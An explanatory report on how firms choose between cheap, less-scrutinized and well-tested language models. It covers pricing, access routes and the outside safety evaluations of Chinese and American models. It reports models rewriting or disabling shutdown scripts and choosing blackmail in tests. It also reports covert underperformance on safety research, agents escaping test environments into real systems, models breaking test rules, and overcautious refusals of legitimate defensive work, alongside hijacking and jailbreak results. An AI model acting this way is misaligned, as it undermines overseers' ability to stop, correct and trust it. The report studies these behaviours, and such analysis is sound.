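# Why firms adopt less-scrutinized AI models, and what limits it

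## What a firm chooses between when it picks an AI model

Large language models, AI systems that read and write text, now answer customers, draft contracts and write software for firms of every size. Few of these firms train their own model. Most buy access to one of the several hundred on the market in 2026. The highest list prices are more than ten times the lowest, and there is far more evidence about how some models behave than others. Some developers publish long reports of safety tests and let outsiders examine their models before release, while others publish a page of benchmark scores. When a firm picks a model, it chooses a price, a level of ability and, often without looking closely, how much it will know about the model's behavior.

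### Tokens, weights and agents

Sellers bill for model use by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word, and usually charge less for input (what the customer sends) than for output (what the model writes). The product page *Grok 4.5* lists $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for the model that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released in July 2026. At those rates, a 1,000-token request with a 300-token reply costs about 0.4 of a US cent. Models need very different numbers of tokens to reach an answer (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*), so the list price is only a partial guide to the bill. A firm's actual cost is the cost per completed task, including all the tokens used and any failed attempts.

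A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers can use the model only through the developer or its licensed partners. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download and run the model. The term covers only the weights, and most developers of open-weight models withhold the training data and code. James Landay of Stanford University, in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), calls this practice "open distribution" to distinguish it from open source. Licences can also restrict who may use the weights and how. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, in July 2026. Moonshot requires a separate agreement from any business that sells model access and takes in more than $20 million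 over twelve months, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

Whoever holds a model's weights controls its safeguards, meaning the filters, refusals and account checks meant to prevent misuse. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological-weapons work and can shut an account. A downloaded model comes without those filters and nobody can withdraw it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Researchers have also easily retrained safe open-weight models to obey harmful requests. Open weights attract many firms because they can run the model locally or adapt it to their own material. In exchange, they give up a little capability. In October 2026 the best open-weight models had a capability lag of a few months, meaning they could do what the leading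 models had been able to do a few months earlier.

On its own, a model only returns text. It becomes an agent, able to carry out a task in many steps, when someone adds a harness. This is software that calls the model repeatedly, feeds the results back to it and lets it use tools such as a browser or a code editor. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge computer scientist interviewed in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, places much of the danger in the harness. An agent with access to a firm's files can do damage that a chatbot cannot. It is also open to agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in material it reads, such as an email, divert it from its user's task. The permissions a firm grants therefore matter as well as the model it picks, and a test of the model alone covers only part of what the firm will run.

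### Five ways to get a model

A firm can get the same model weights by several routes. The route, more than the model's name, determines who sees the firm's data, who can add safeguards, and whom the firm can hold to a promise.

A firm that buys a model directly from its developer sends its text to that developer. Developers now compete on how long they keep this text. In 2026 Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for business customers who want Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, arguing that some attacks are spread over many requests and can't be detected from any single one. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI was testing a system in August that looks for the same patterns but sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, without the underlying prompts. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also allow it to run safety reviews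 on the text it keeps, even if the customer previously had a zero-retention arrangement. The developer can tighten its safeguards while the model is in use, and the firm can add its own.

The direct buyer also has a contract with the developer. Anthropic agrees in its commercial terms that customers own the model's outputs. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, describes an indemnity (a promise to cover the customer's loss) against third-party intellectual-property claims, except where the customer has altered the outputs or combined them with other material. Both promises concern rights in text, so neither covers the loss when an AI support agent pays refunds to the wrong people.

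Large cloud companies offer many developers' models from their own data centres. On Amazon Bedrock, the model service of Amazon's cloud arm AWS, AWS handles prompts and answers and the developer does not receive them, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to Claude Fable 5 and its successors 5.1 and 5.2, so AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may review them itself. As recently as June 2026, Bedrock customers had to share this data with Anthropic to use Fable 5, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported. Rules can differ even between models from one developer. AWS retains any traffic to OpenAI's closed models that automatic classifiers flag, but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

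Anthropic and AWS both provide safeguards when a firm buys Claude through AWS. Fable 5's classifiers, which block some cybersecurity and biology requests, stay in place, and AWS offers content filters and personal-data detection that the customer can configure. Both companies also make promises to these customers, since AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* includes Anthropic's own terms for Claude.

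An inference provider is a company that runs models, often open-weight ones that others developed, and sells access to them. Morph, for instance, has listed Kimi K3 at slightly less than Moonshot charges. Many firms reach such providers through a model router, a service or program that sends each request to one of several models by price, quality or rule. OpenRouter, a large one, connects to over 400 models from more than 70 providers, according to Real Python's *OpenRouter*. OpenRouter's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that a customer can have the service favour the cheapest provider of a model, and that a request passes automatically to the next provider if one returns an error. Unless a firm restricts which providers it uses, it may not know in advance which company will process its text, and the providers' policies differ. OpenRouter sorts them into those that store nothing routinely,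 those that store text only to prevent abuse, and those that may keep it longer and train on it. By default, OpenRouter itself keeps metadata such as token counts but, with a few exceptions, not the text.

When another company hosts an open-weight model, the original developer cannot see or screen the traffic. The safeguards are those the provider and the firm install. The provider's contract may also offer the firm little protection. According to ConductAtlas, the inference provider Together AI makes customers responsible for complying with the terms of third-party models, lets those terms override its own, and disclaims warranties on accuracy, reliability and security.

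A firm can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, that this interests financial and healthcare firms because no outside company needs to see their data. But the firm has to do considerable work to choose, host and evaluate the model and to check the source of the download for malware. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. Landay warned in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that users might not know whether such models "phone home" with their data. Weights are only numbers and can't send data by themselves, but the software around them can, and so can an agent with network access. The firm controls every safeguard and can remove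 any of them, but it has nobody to hold to a promise, since a downloaded file, as Taboga observes, is not a counterparty and indemnifies no one.

A firm sometimes adopts a model unknowingly, inside software it buys. In March 2026 the American start-up Cursor, whose coding tool is now called Grok Build, launched its Composer 2 model without disclosing that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot. The origin came out only after Moonshot employees examined the product, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Moonshot then confirmed, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, that Cursor had an authorised commercial arrangement through the inference provider Fireworks. Nothing suggests that Cursor breached the licence. But when Cursor launched the model, a customer whose rules excluded Chinese models, or who wanted to check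 the base model's safety record, had no way to know that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. When a firm gets a model this way, its data goes to the software vendor and perhaps to a provider behind it. The vendor decides on the safeguards and is the party the firm can hold to account, but only for what the software contract promises.

### What scrutiny consists of

A less-scrutinized model is one with little public or independent evidence about its alignment, safeguards and security. Alignment is the extent to which a model does what its developers and users intend, including when it is unobserved, under pressure or working on long tasks.

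The most common evidence is the developer's own tests, usually published at release in a document called a system card. Not every model has one. handyai noted in *Model Drop* that Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, launched without a system card. Outside evaluators, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, are more credible because they did not build the product. Before release, they depend on the developer for access. After release, anyone with access can test a model, and if it is open-weight, they can work on the weights themselves. Outside evaluators vary in how independent they are. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from its Chinese competitor Z.ai, and judged it a serious cyberattack risk.

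Some developers adopt a safety framework, a written commitment about which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Some also report incidents. OpenAI admitted that in the summer of 2026 an experimental model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This counts against the model, but a buyer can take it into account. A developer that has reported no incidents may have had none, or may not have looked for them. According to Taboga, security auditors found that an earlier version of Kimi had disclosed one user's résumé to a stranger.

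The remaining evidence comes from the firm's own tests of the model. In August 2026, SmartBear, a software company that Kulp interviewed, was running an extensive experiment to find out where open-weight models made financial sense. A firm's own tests fit its work better than anyone else's can, but most firms design them to measure cost and quality. Firms need something broader, called assurance, which is evidence or an enforceable promise that a model behaves acceptably.

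### Why quality tests do not reveal alignment

A typical trial consists of a few hundred ordinary tasks whose results staff can grade. Public benchmarks are similar but use harder questions. Both measure what a model can do when the task is benign and someone is checking. Alignment concerns how a model behaves in situations these tests leave out, where nobody checks the work, the goal is hard to reach honestly, or the incoming text contains an attacker's instructions. Two models can give the same correct answers throughout a trial and behave quite differently in those situations.

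Harmful behaviour is harder to detect in a trial when it is rare. If a model does something harmful in one of every 10,000 tasks on average, a trial of 500 tasks has about a 95% chance (0.9999 to the power of 500) of showing no instance. After adopting the model, the firm would encounter the behaviour about 100 times per million tasks. A larger trial helps only with failures that its tasks can trigger.

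Kimi K3's high benchmark score and one of its behavioural faults may share a cause. At release, the model ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office projects. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement, lists "excessive proactiveness" among the model's limitations, meaning that it may make decisions the user did not expect when it meets a minor problem or an ambiguous instruction. Moonshot attributes this to training that stressed long, difficult tasks, the kind AA-Briefcase tests. It leaves the safeguard to the buyer, advising firms that need an agent to stay within bounds to write explicit constraints into its instructions.

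Safeguards can even count against a model in quality tests. Moonshot AI noted that a tenth of the tasks in one of its in-house coding benchmarks had set off the cyber-misuse protection of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which presumably lowered its score. Safeguards can also make a model less useful in practice. Hall reports that when Hugging Face investigated the break-in, it turned to a Chinese open-weight model because the commercial American models it had tried first would not analyse some of the malicious code.

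### Cheap, open-weight, Chinese and less-scrutinized

These four properties are distinct, and real models combine them in most of the possible ways, but discussion of this market often treats them as one. There is some basis for this, since with rare exceptions the largest and best open-weight models of 2026 came from China (RedMonk, 2026), and many of them were cheap.

Kimi K3 was Chinese and open-weight, but Moonshot priced it close to frontier models, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Grok 4.5, a closed model (modelcompare.dev) that SpaceXAI trained in Memphis, Tennessee, came out in the same month at less than half K3's output price. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) put Grok 4.5's output price at about a quarter of that of Claude Opus 4.8, another closed American model. American companies also publish open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma,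 Nvidia's Nemotron, and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Composer 2.5 is hard to classify because it is an American product that Cursor built from Chinese weights.

A model's nationality affects some risks, but how a firm accesses the model matters as much. One of the buyers' worries Taboga lists is that Chinese laws oblige companies to cooperate with state intelligence. Those laws directly concern a firm that sends its text to Moonshot's own service, but they matter much less to a firm that runs K3 on its own machines, because Moonshot then holds none of its text. The amount of scrutiny a model has received is separate from both nationality and access. Open weights make outside testing easier, and a Chinese model that evaluators have downloaded and examined at length can be better understood than a closed American one whose developer publishes little. Nor does more scrutiny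 mean that a model behaves better. GLM-5.3 did badly in a detailed outside assessment, and a model that nobody has examined may behave perfectly well.

A hypothetical firm runs a support desk that handles one million tasks a year, each a customer's question, complaint or refund request, and wants an AI agent to take them over. One model is expensive, and its developer has published extensive tests and let outsiders check them. Another costs much less and did nearly as well in the firm's trial, but almost nothing is known about what it does when an email contains hidden instructions, or when the quickest way to close a complaint is to invent a policy. The cheaper model could be American or Chinese, open-weight or closed. The firm would save money on every task and see the saving on its first monthly bill, but it cannot tell from the trial whether the extra risk is large or nil.

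## What outside testing shows about less-scrutinized models

A firm that cannot learn enough from its own trial can look for outside evidence, but how much it finds depends heavily on the model. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published coding results that placed the model roughly between two versions of Claude Opus. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published three weeks later, Z.ai had reported no benchmark results on hacking ability, resistance to agent hijacking or safeguards. At release, a buyer could compare GLM-5.2 with Claude on coding but had no figures from Z.ai on how it would respond to a malicious email.

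Governments have filled some of these gaps, particularly on hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, although their simulated network had no defenders to interrupt it, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. These results help a firm judge what criminals might do with K3, but not how K3 would handle a refund request. Agarwal's *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (2026), a small one-author study, set out to assess K3's intentions, noting that the model had been released with an assessment only of its abilities.

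### How nine developers compare

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, grades AI developers twice a year in its *AI Safety Index*. For the summer 2026 edition, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using public documents and a questionnaire. The evidence covered 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous abilities, lets outsiders test before release and protects whistleblowers. Seven outside academics and governance experts graded each company in six domains, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. The table gives the overall results and the grades for risk assessment, which covers internal and external testing, and information sharing. Both domains affect how much a buyer can know.

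| Company | Home | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | UK and US | C (2.01) | C+ | B- |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | D |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | US | F (0.65) | D- | D |
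| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | D- |

The three F grades went to one American, one Chinese and one European company. They also weren't limited to developers of open-weight models, since xAI's Grok 4.5 is closed.

The reviewers mostly graded what companies do rather than how their models behave. Only four of the 37 indicators are model scores on safety benchmarks. Several others, such as a company's military contracts or its stance on regulation, have little bearing on whether a support agent will invent a policy. The grades also depend on disclosure. The five companies that answered the institute's questionnaire took the top five places. Answering is itself an indicator, and the answers gave reviewers evidence on other points.

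A low grade can therefore mean that a company did little testing or that it published little. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, had no published safety framework when the institute collected its evidence. Yet Chang and Hsiao write in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that it had reportedly completed an internal study of its models' risks and kept the results private. They relied on a newspaper report with unnamed sources. They attribute such silence among Chinese companies partly to Beijing's caution about the subject. A buyer can't use an unpublished study, but its existence is a reason not to treat a company's silence as proof that it neglected testing.

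### From DeepSeek's 2025 models to GLM-5.3

Tests of the models give more direct evidence, though it goes out of date quickly. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from the weights rather than through DeepSeek's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so any filters on that service could not have affected the results.

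The gaps in security were large. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times likelier than agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details, all in a simulation. CAISI also sent the models openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests and the American models with 8%, as NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports. (NIST is the standards agency that houses CAISI.)

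To estimate how much harm to expect, a firm needs the underlying rates, not just a ratio such as 12 to 1, and some idea of how often anyone will attack it. Suppose that 1,000 of the support desk's million messages a year contain hidden instructions. If the better agent follows one in 500 of them, it causes two hijackings a year, and an agent 12 times as likely to follow them causes 24. If the better agent follows only one in 50,000, the worse one causes a hijacking about once in four years.

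CAISI's parent department also had a stake in the result. In the same release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". This political framing is a reason to read the conclusions with care, but it could hardly explain a gap of 94% to 8%. A better reason not to generalise from the figures is that they cover three models, and DeepSeek has since released several others. The figures also do not isolate the effect of open weights, because gpt-oss is open-weight too.

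CAISI's July 2026 results for GLM-5.2 were much better on hijacking. Its staff tried 31 publicly known attacks, chose the most effective one for each situation, and never hijacked the model. They then used an automated system to search for new attacks suited to the model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task, and CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

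GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were uneven. It refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI had it build working attacks on software step by step without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. A government worried about misuse and a firm worried about hostile emails could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same assessment.

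Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, showed a fault closer to what an ordinary buyer might encounter. Reuters reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) that the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the security research firm Irregular had explicitly told it not to. It reached correct answers while breaking the rules of the test. Irregular warned that tests measuring only whether a model succeeds could overlook such violations. Firms' own trials usually measure only whether the model succeeds.

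By September 2026, Reuters had also found at least 20 studies and evaluations that documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. This is good evidence that the problems exist, but without a matching count for American models, it doesn't show that Chinese models behave worse.

Outsiders have tested many models' resistance to hijacking under the same conditions. In a public contest hosted by the security company Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models and did not consistently follow capability, so a buyer cannot infer a model's resistance to hijacking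 from its capability ranking. Attacks that beat the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the less resistant ones, but the reverse did not hold. Attackers who focus on the best-defended models may therefore end up with tools that work on the others.

### Two Chinese assessments of DeepSeek

In the second half of 2026, two Beijing organisations published detailed safety tests of DeepSeek's newer models. DeepSeek paid for one of them, the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) by Concordia AI, a safety consultancy. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. It told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek had agreed not to review, change or block the findings, according to Stan's summary of the newspaper's account in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026). The two companies fixed the fee in advance, so it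 did not depend on the results. Although DeepSeek was the customer, the report includes several findings that a customer would have preferred to leave out.

The open-weight model came out on August 13, 2026. Concordia AI compared it with DeepSeek's April version, V4 Pro 0424, and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the 84-page report covers 36 evaluations, of which 16 test what the model can do, 13 test what it tends to do and 7 test how well it resists attack. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning behaviour that would make an AI system hard to supervise or stop.

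In all five areas, the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best closed and the best open-weight models. It could help a user find and exploit software weaknesses but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than the April version's. It avoided persuading people on harmful topics more often than the April version did, but still clearly less often than the other models. Concordia AI judged it substantially safer overall than its predecessor.

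The results depended heavily on guardrails, the protections that a host adds around a model. Concordia AI tested the model with and without them. In the shutdown tests, the model could rewrite the script that was about to turn it off. It did so in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. With guardrails on, it matched or outperformed the comparable open-weight models.

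The 40% figure may be higher or lower than the true rate. Concordia AI frequently found signs in the test logs that the model recognised it was being evaluated, and the shutdown benchmark was one of those where this happened most. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would at work, or it may treat the situation as make-believe and do things it would not do in a real one. Concordia AI advises caution in interpreting these results. It also saw some tendency in the model to search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem, though it found few outright shortcuts.

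A month earlier, the safety organisation Fangcun AI had tested a different model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, in 34 evaluations. Fangcun took no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek and used the public service. Reuters reported the results in AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun, too, found that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested.

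The 39% and 40% come from different models and set-ups, so their closeness may be a coincidence. Still, two groups with different funding found the same kind of behaviour in related models, which makes it less likely that one badly designed test produced it. The Fangcun result also suggests an easy precaution, which is to write permission to be shut down into an agent's instructions. But instructions did not always work. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although Fangcun had told it not to interfere with that program. For a firm running several agents on the same machines, such interference is a more realistic worry than resistance to shutdown.

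### The case for less-scrutinized models

Defenders of open-weight models can reply that these models are easier to examine than any closed model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, so it did not depend on Z.ai for access. Anyone with enough hardware can repeat the tests on the same weights. A closed model's developer decides what outsiders can test and can change the model afterwards. Only the developer can switch off the surrounding filters to show how the model behaves without them.

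DeepSeek V4 Pro has had enough outside testing that "less-scrutinized" no longer describes it well, even though its developer received an F in July. By the end of November 2026, CAISI had tested the model's abilities and cost, the American research group FAR.AI had found its built-in safeguards brittle, and Concordia AI had published its 84-page report.

Open weights make this work possible but don't ensure that anyone does it. Nobody can determine Kimi K3's intentions by reading its 2.8 trillion parameters, so most testers run the model and observe its behavior, as they would with a closed model. Anyone can also retrain an open-weight model, and testing the original reveals little about how an altered copy will behave.

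A second argument is that thorough testing has not prevented serious incidents with the leading closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI received the two highest grades in the index, and both disclosed such incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring their evaluation. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned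 because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on coding tasks presented as safety research. The model completed about 10% of the graded items on those tasks, compared with about 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. It did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Few firms do safety research, and the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, so a support desk might never see this fault. But any customer would find it hard to detect a model doing some jobs less well than it could without saying so.

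Reuters noted that, unlike in the American incidents, there was no evidence that agents running on Chinese models had escaped their operators' control by themselves. This could count in favour of the Chinese models, but it may equally reflect their weaker hacking abilities. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios in Irregular's tests, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment that was not identical. American developers also ran their strongest models in hacking tests and published what went wrong, which is partly why the best-examined models have the longest list of known failures.

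Strict safeguards can also fail the people they should protect. *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that the American models that refused to help Hugging Face investigate could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) argues that closed models are not inherently safer. The incidents support that claim, but they do not show that an untested model is as safe as a tested one. A single case in which a looser model was useful also does not show how often looser models do harm.

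### What a buyer can infer

A reported failure shows that a model can fail in a certain way, but rarely shows how often it would do so in a firm's own work. DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of cases that Concordia AI had designed to elicit that behavior, and most support-desk tasks don't create those conditions. Comparisons between models on the same test are usually more informative than the rates themselves, if the buyer checks how the testers set up each model. In its GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with their developers' extra filters and GLM-5.2 with none, because a firm that hosts GLM-5.2 itself would get none by default. The comparison is fair for such a firm, but one that buys GLM-5.2 from a host with good filters may get a safer product than CAISI tested.

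One test is not enough to judge a model's safety. In August 2026 Agarwal tested an earlier version of DeepSeek V4 Pro on a fixed set of jailbreaks, and it resisted them better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. In a scripted scenario that gave the models an opportunity for blackmail, the DeepSeek model took it in 98% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. A buyer who saw only one of these results would misjudge which model is safer for some uses.

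When nobody has published anything about a model, a buyer has to plan for a wider range of possibilities with less guidance on which precautions to take, though the buyer can't conclude that the model is dangerous. A firm that has read Fangcun's results, by contrast, knows to permit shutdown explicitly and to keep agents from controlling each other's programs.

Published results also go out of date. Concordia AI's report came out about 15 weeks after the model it covers. By then DeepSeek had released V4.1 Flash. According to Fangcun, V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter in its first week, before Fangcun had published any results. V4 Pro improved between its April and August versions, which suggests that a buyer should not assume an old fault persists. A buyer also should not assume that a new version has kept the old one's good behaviour.

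The same version of a model can give different results on different hosts. Agarwal tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, with its filter active and step-by-step reasoning on, and on weights hosted by Together AI, with no such filter and reasoning off. K3 chose blackmail in 4% of runs on Moonshot's service and in 22% to 26% on Together AI's. Its score on a test of honesty under pressure was 0.94 on Moonshot's service and 0.51 on Together AI's. The filter also blocked harmless requests. Moonshot's service refused 70% of one set, compared with 4% at Together AI. Agarwal changed the filter and the reasoning setting together, so the figures do not show which mattered more, and the tests used single exchanges without tools. But the gap is wide enough to matter to a buyer, and Concordia AI found a similar dependence on guardrails in DeepSeek's model.

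A firm that reads a safety report therefore needs to check whether the model version, host and guardrails tested match those it is about to buy. If the support desk later moves the same model to a cheaper host, it should repeat its own safety tests, because the published results may no longer apply.

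## How price gaps and near-equal performance draw work to cheaper models

Firms usually consider a cheaper model or host because list prices differ so much, but a firm that compares only list prices will often overestimate the saving. The actual saving also depends on how many tokens each model uses, how often each one fails, and how much a failure costs the firm.

### List prices and the cost of finished work

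Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs each new model through the same tests of reasoning, coding and scientific knowledge and combines the scores in its Intelligence Index. Because the tests are the same, the cost of running them all depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price of those tokens. Taboga compared this cost with the list price, in dollars per million tokens, for Kimi K3 and five contemporary models.

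| Model | Access | Input price | Output price | Cost of running the tests | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | open-weight | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | open-weight | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
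| Grok 4.5 | closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's output tokens cost 6.8 times as much as GLM-5.2's, but running the tests on Sol cost only 4.8 times as much. Input prices differed less, by 3.6 to 1, and the two models may have used different numbers of tokens. Moonshot charged half of Sol's output price for Kimi K3, but running the tests on K3 cost only 29% less than on Sol, because K3 wrote about 130 million output tokens, compared with a median of about 63 million for other models. Grok 4.5's test run even cost 10% less than GLM-5.2's, although its input and output tokens were both more expensive.

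K3 cost less, but it was also the slowest of the six. A support desk with a customer waiting might pay more for a faster model. GLM-5.2, however, was both cheap and by far the fastest.

The price gap between Sol and Fable 5 depends on how costs are counted. By Taboga's totals, testing Sol cost 61% as much as testing Fable 5. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) used the average cost per task and put Sol at about a third of Fable 5's cost. Sol's average was $1.04, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks*. The two ratios can differ if the average gives some tests more weight, but a discrepancy this large is a good reason not to rely on any single ratio.

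These comparisons mostly compare cheap models with flagships. Buyers who can accept a less capable model should also compare models of similar ability, as CAISI has done twice for DeepSeek. NIST reported that in CAISI's September 2025 tests, one American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best model on 13 benchmarks and cost 35% less on average. But in May 2026, CAISI (2026) compared the April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, and found DeepSeek's model cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, it cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini.

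The range is wide partly because neither model was cheaper for every type of token. DeepSeek charged less than OpenAI for output ($3.48 per million tokens against $4.50) but more than twice as much for new input ($1.74 against $0.75). It charged about a fifth of OpenAI's price for cached input, which is text that the model has recently processed and the developer bills at a discount. An agent that rereads the same files at every step uses a lot of cached input, so DeepSeek could be cheaper for that work but not for a series of short, unrelated questions.

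CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model that neither did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks nor cost significantly more per token. That makes it a suitable model to compare with V4 Pro, but a firm that now pays for Claude Opus can learn very little from the comparison about what it would save by switching. CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved, so its figures exclude the cost of failed attempts.

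Some of these prices were out of date by autumn. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) listed GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 for input and $20 for output in September, down from $5 and $30. If Sol's token use had not changed, its test run in Taboga's table would have cost between about $2,300 and $2,750 at the new prices, depending on the mix of input and output. K3's run had cost $2,437, so unless Moonshot also cut its price, K3 had lost most or all of its cost advantage over Sol within two months.

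The gap between the most and least expensive models had widened. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, cost $10 and $50, two and a half times as much as Sol. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, a small open-weight model, scored 50 on the index at about $0.028 per task. The higher-scoring models on a chart that Willison described cost between $0.40 and $3 per task, roughly 14 to 100 times as much.

### How far behind the cheaper models are

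To measure the difference in ability, CAISI treats models as students sitting an exam. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, in which each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI records which models solved which tasks and finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI then plots the ability of the best American and Chinese models against their release dates. The horizontal distance between the two trend lines is the capability lag in months.

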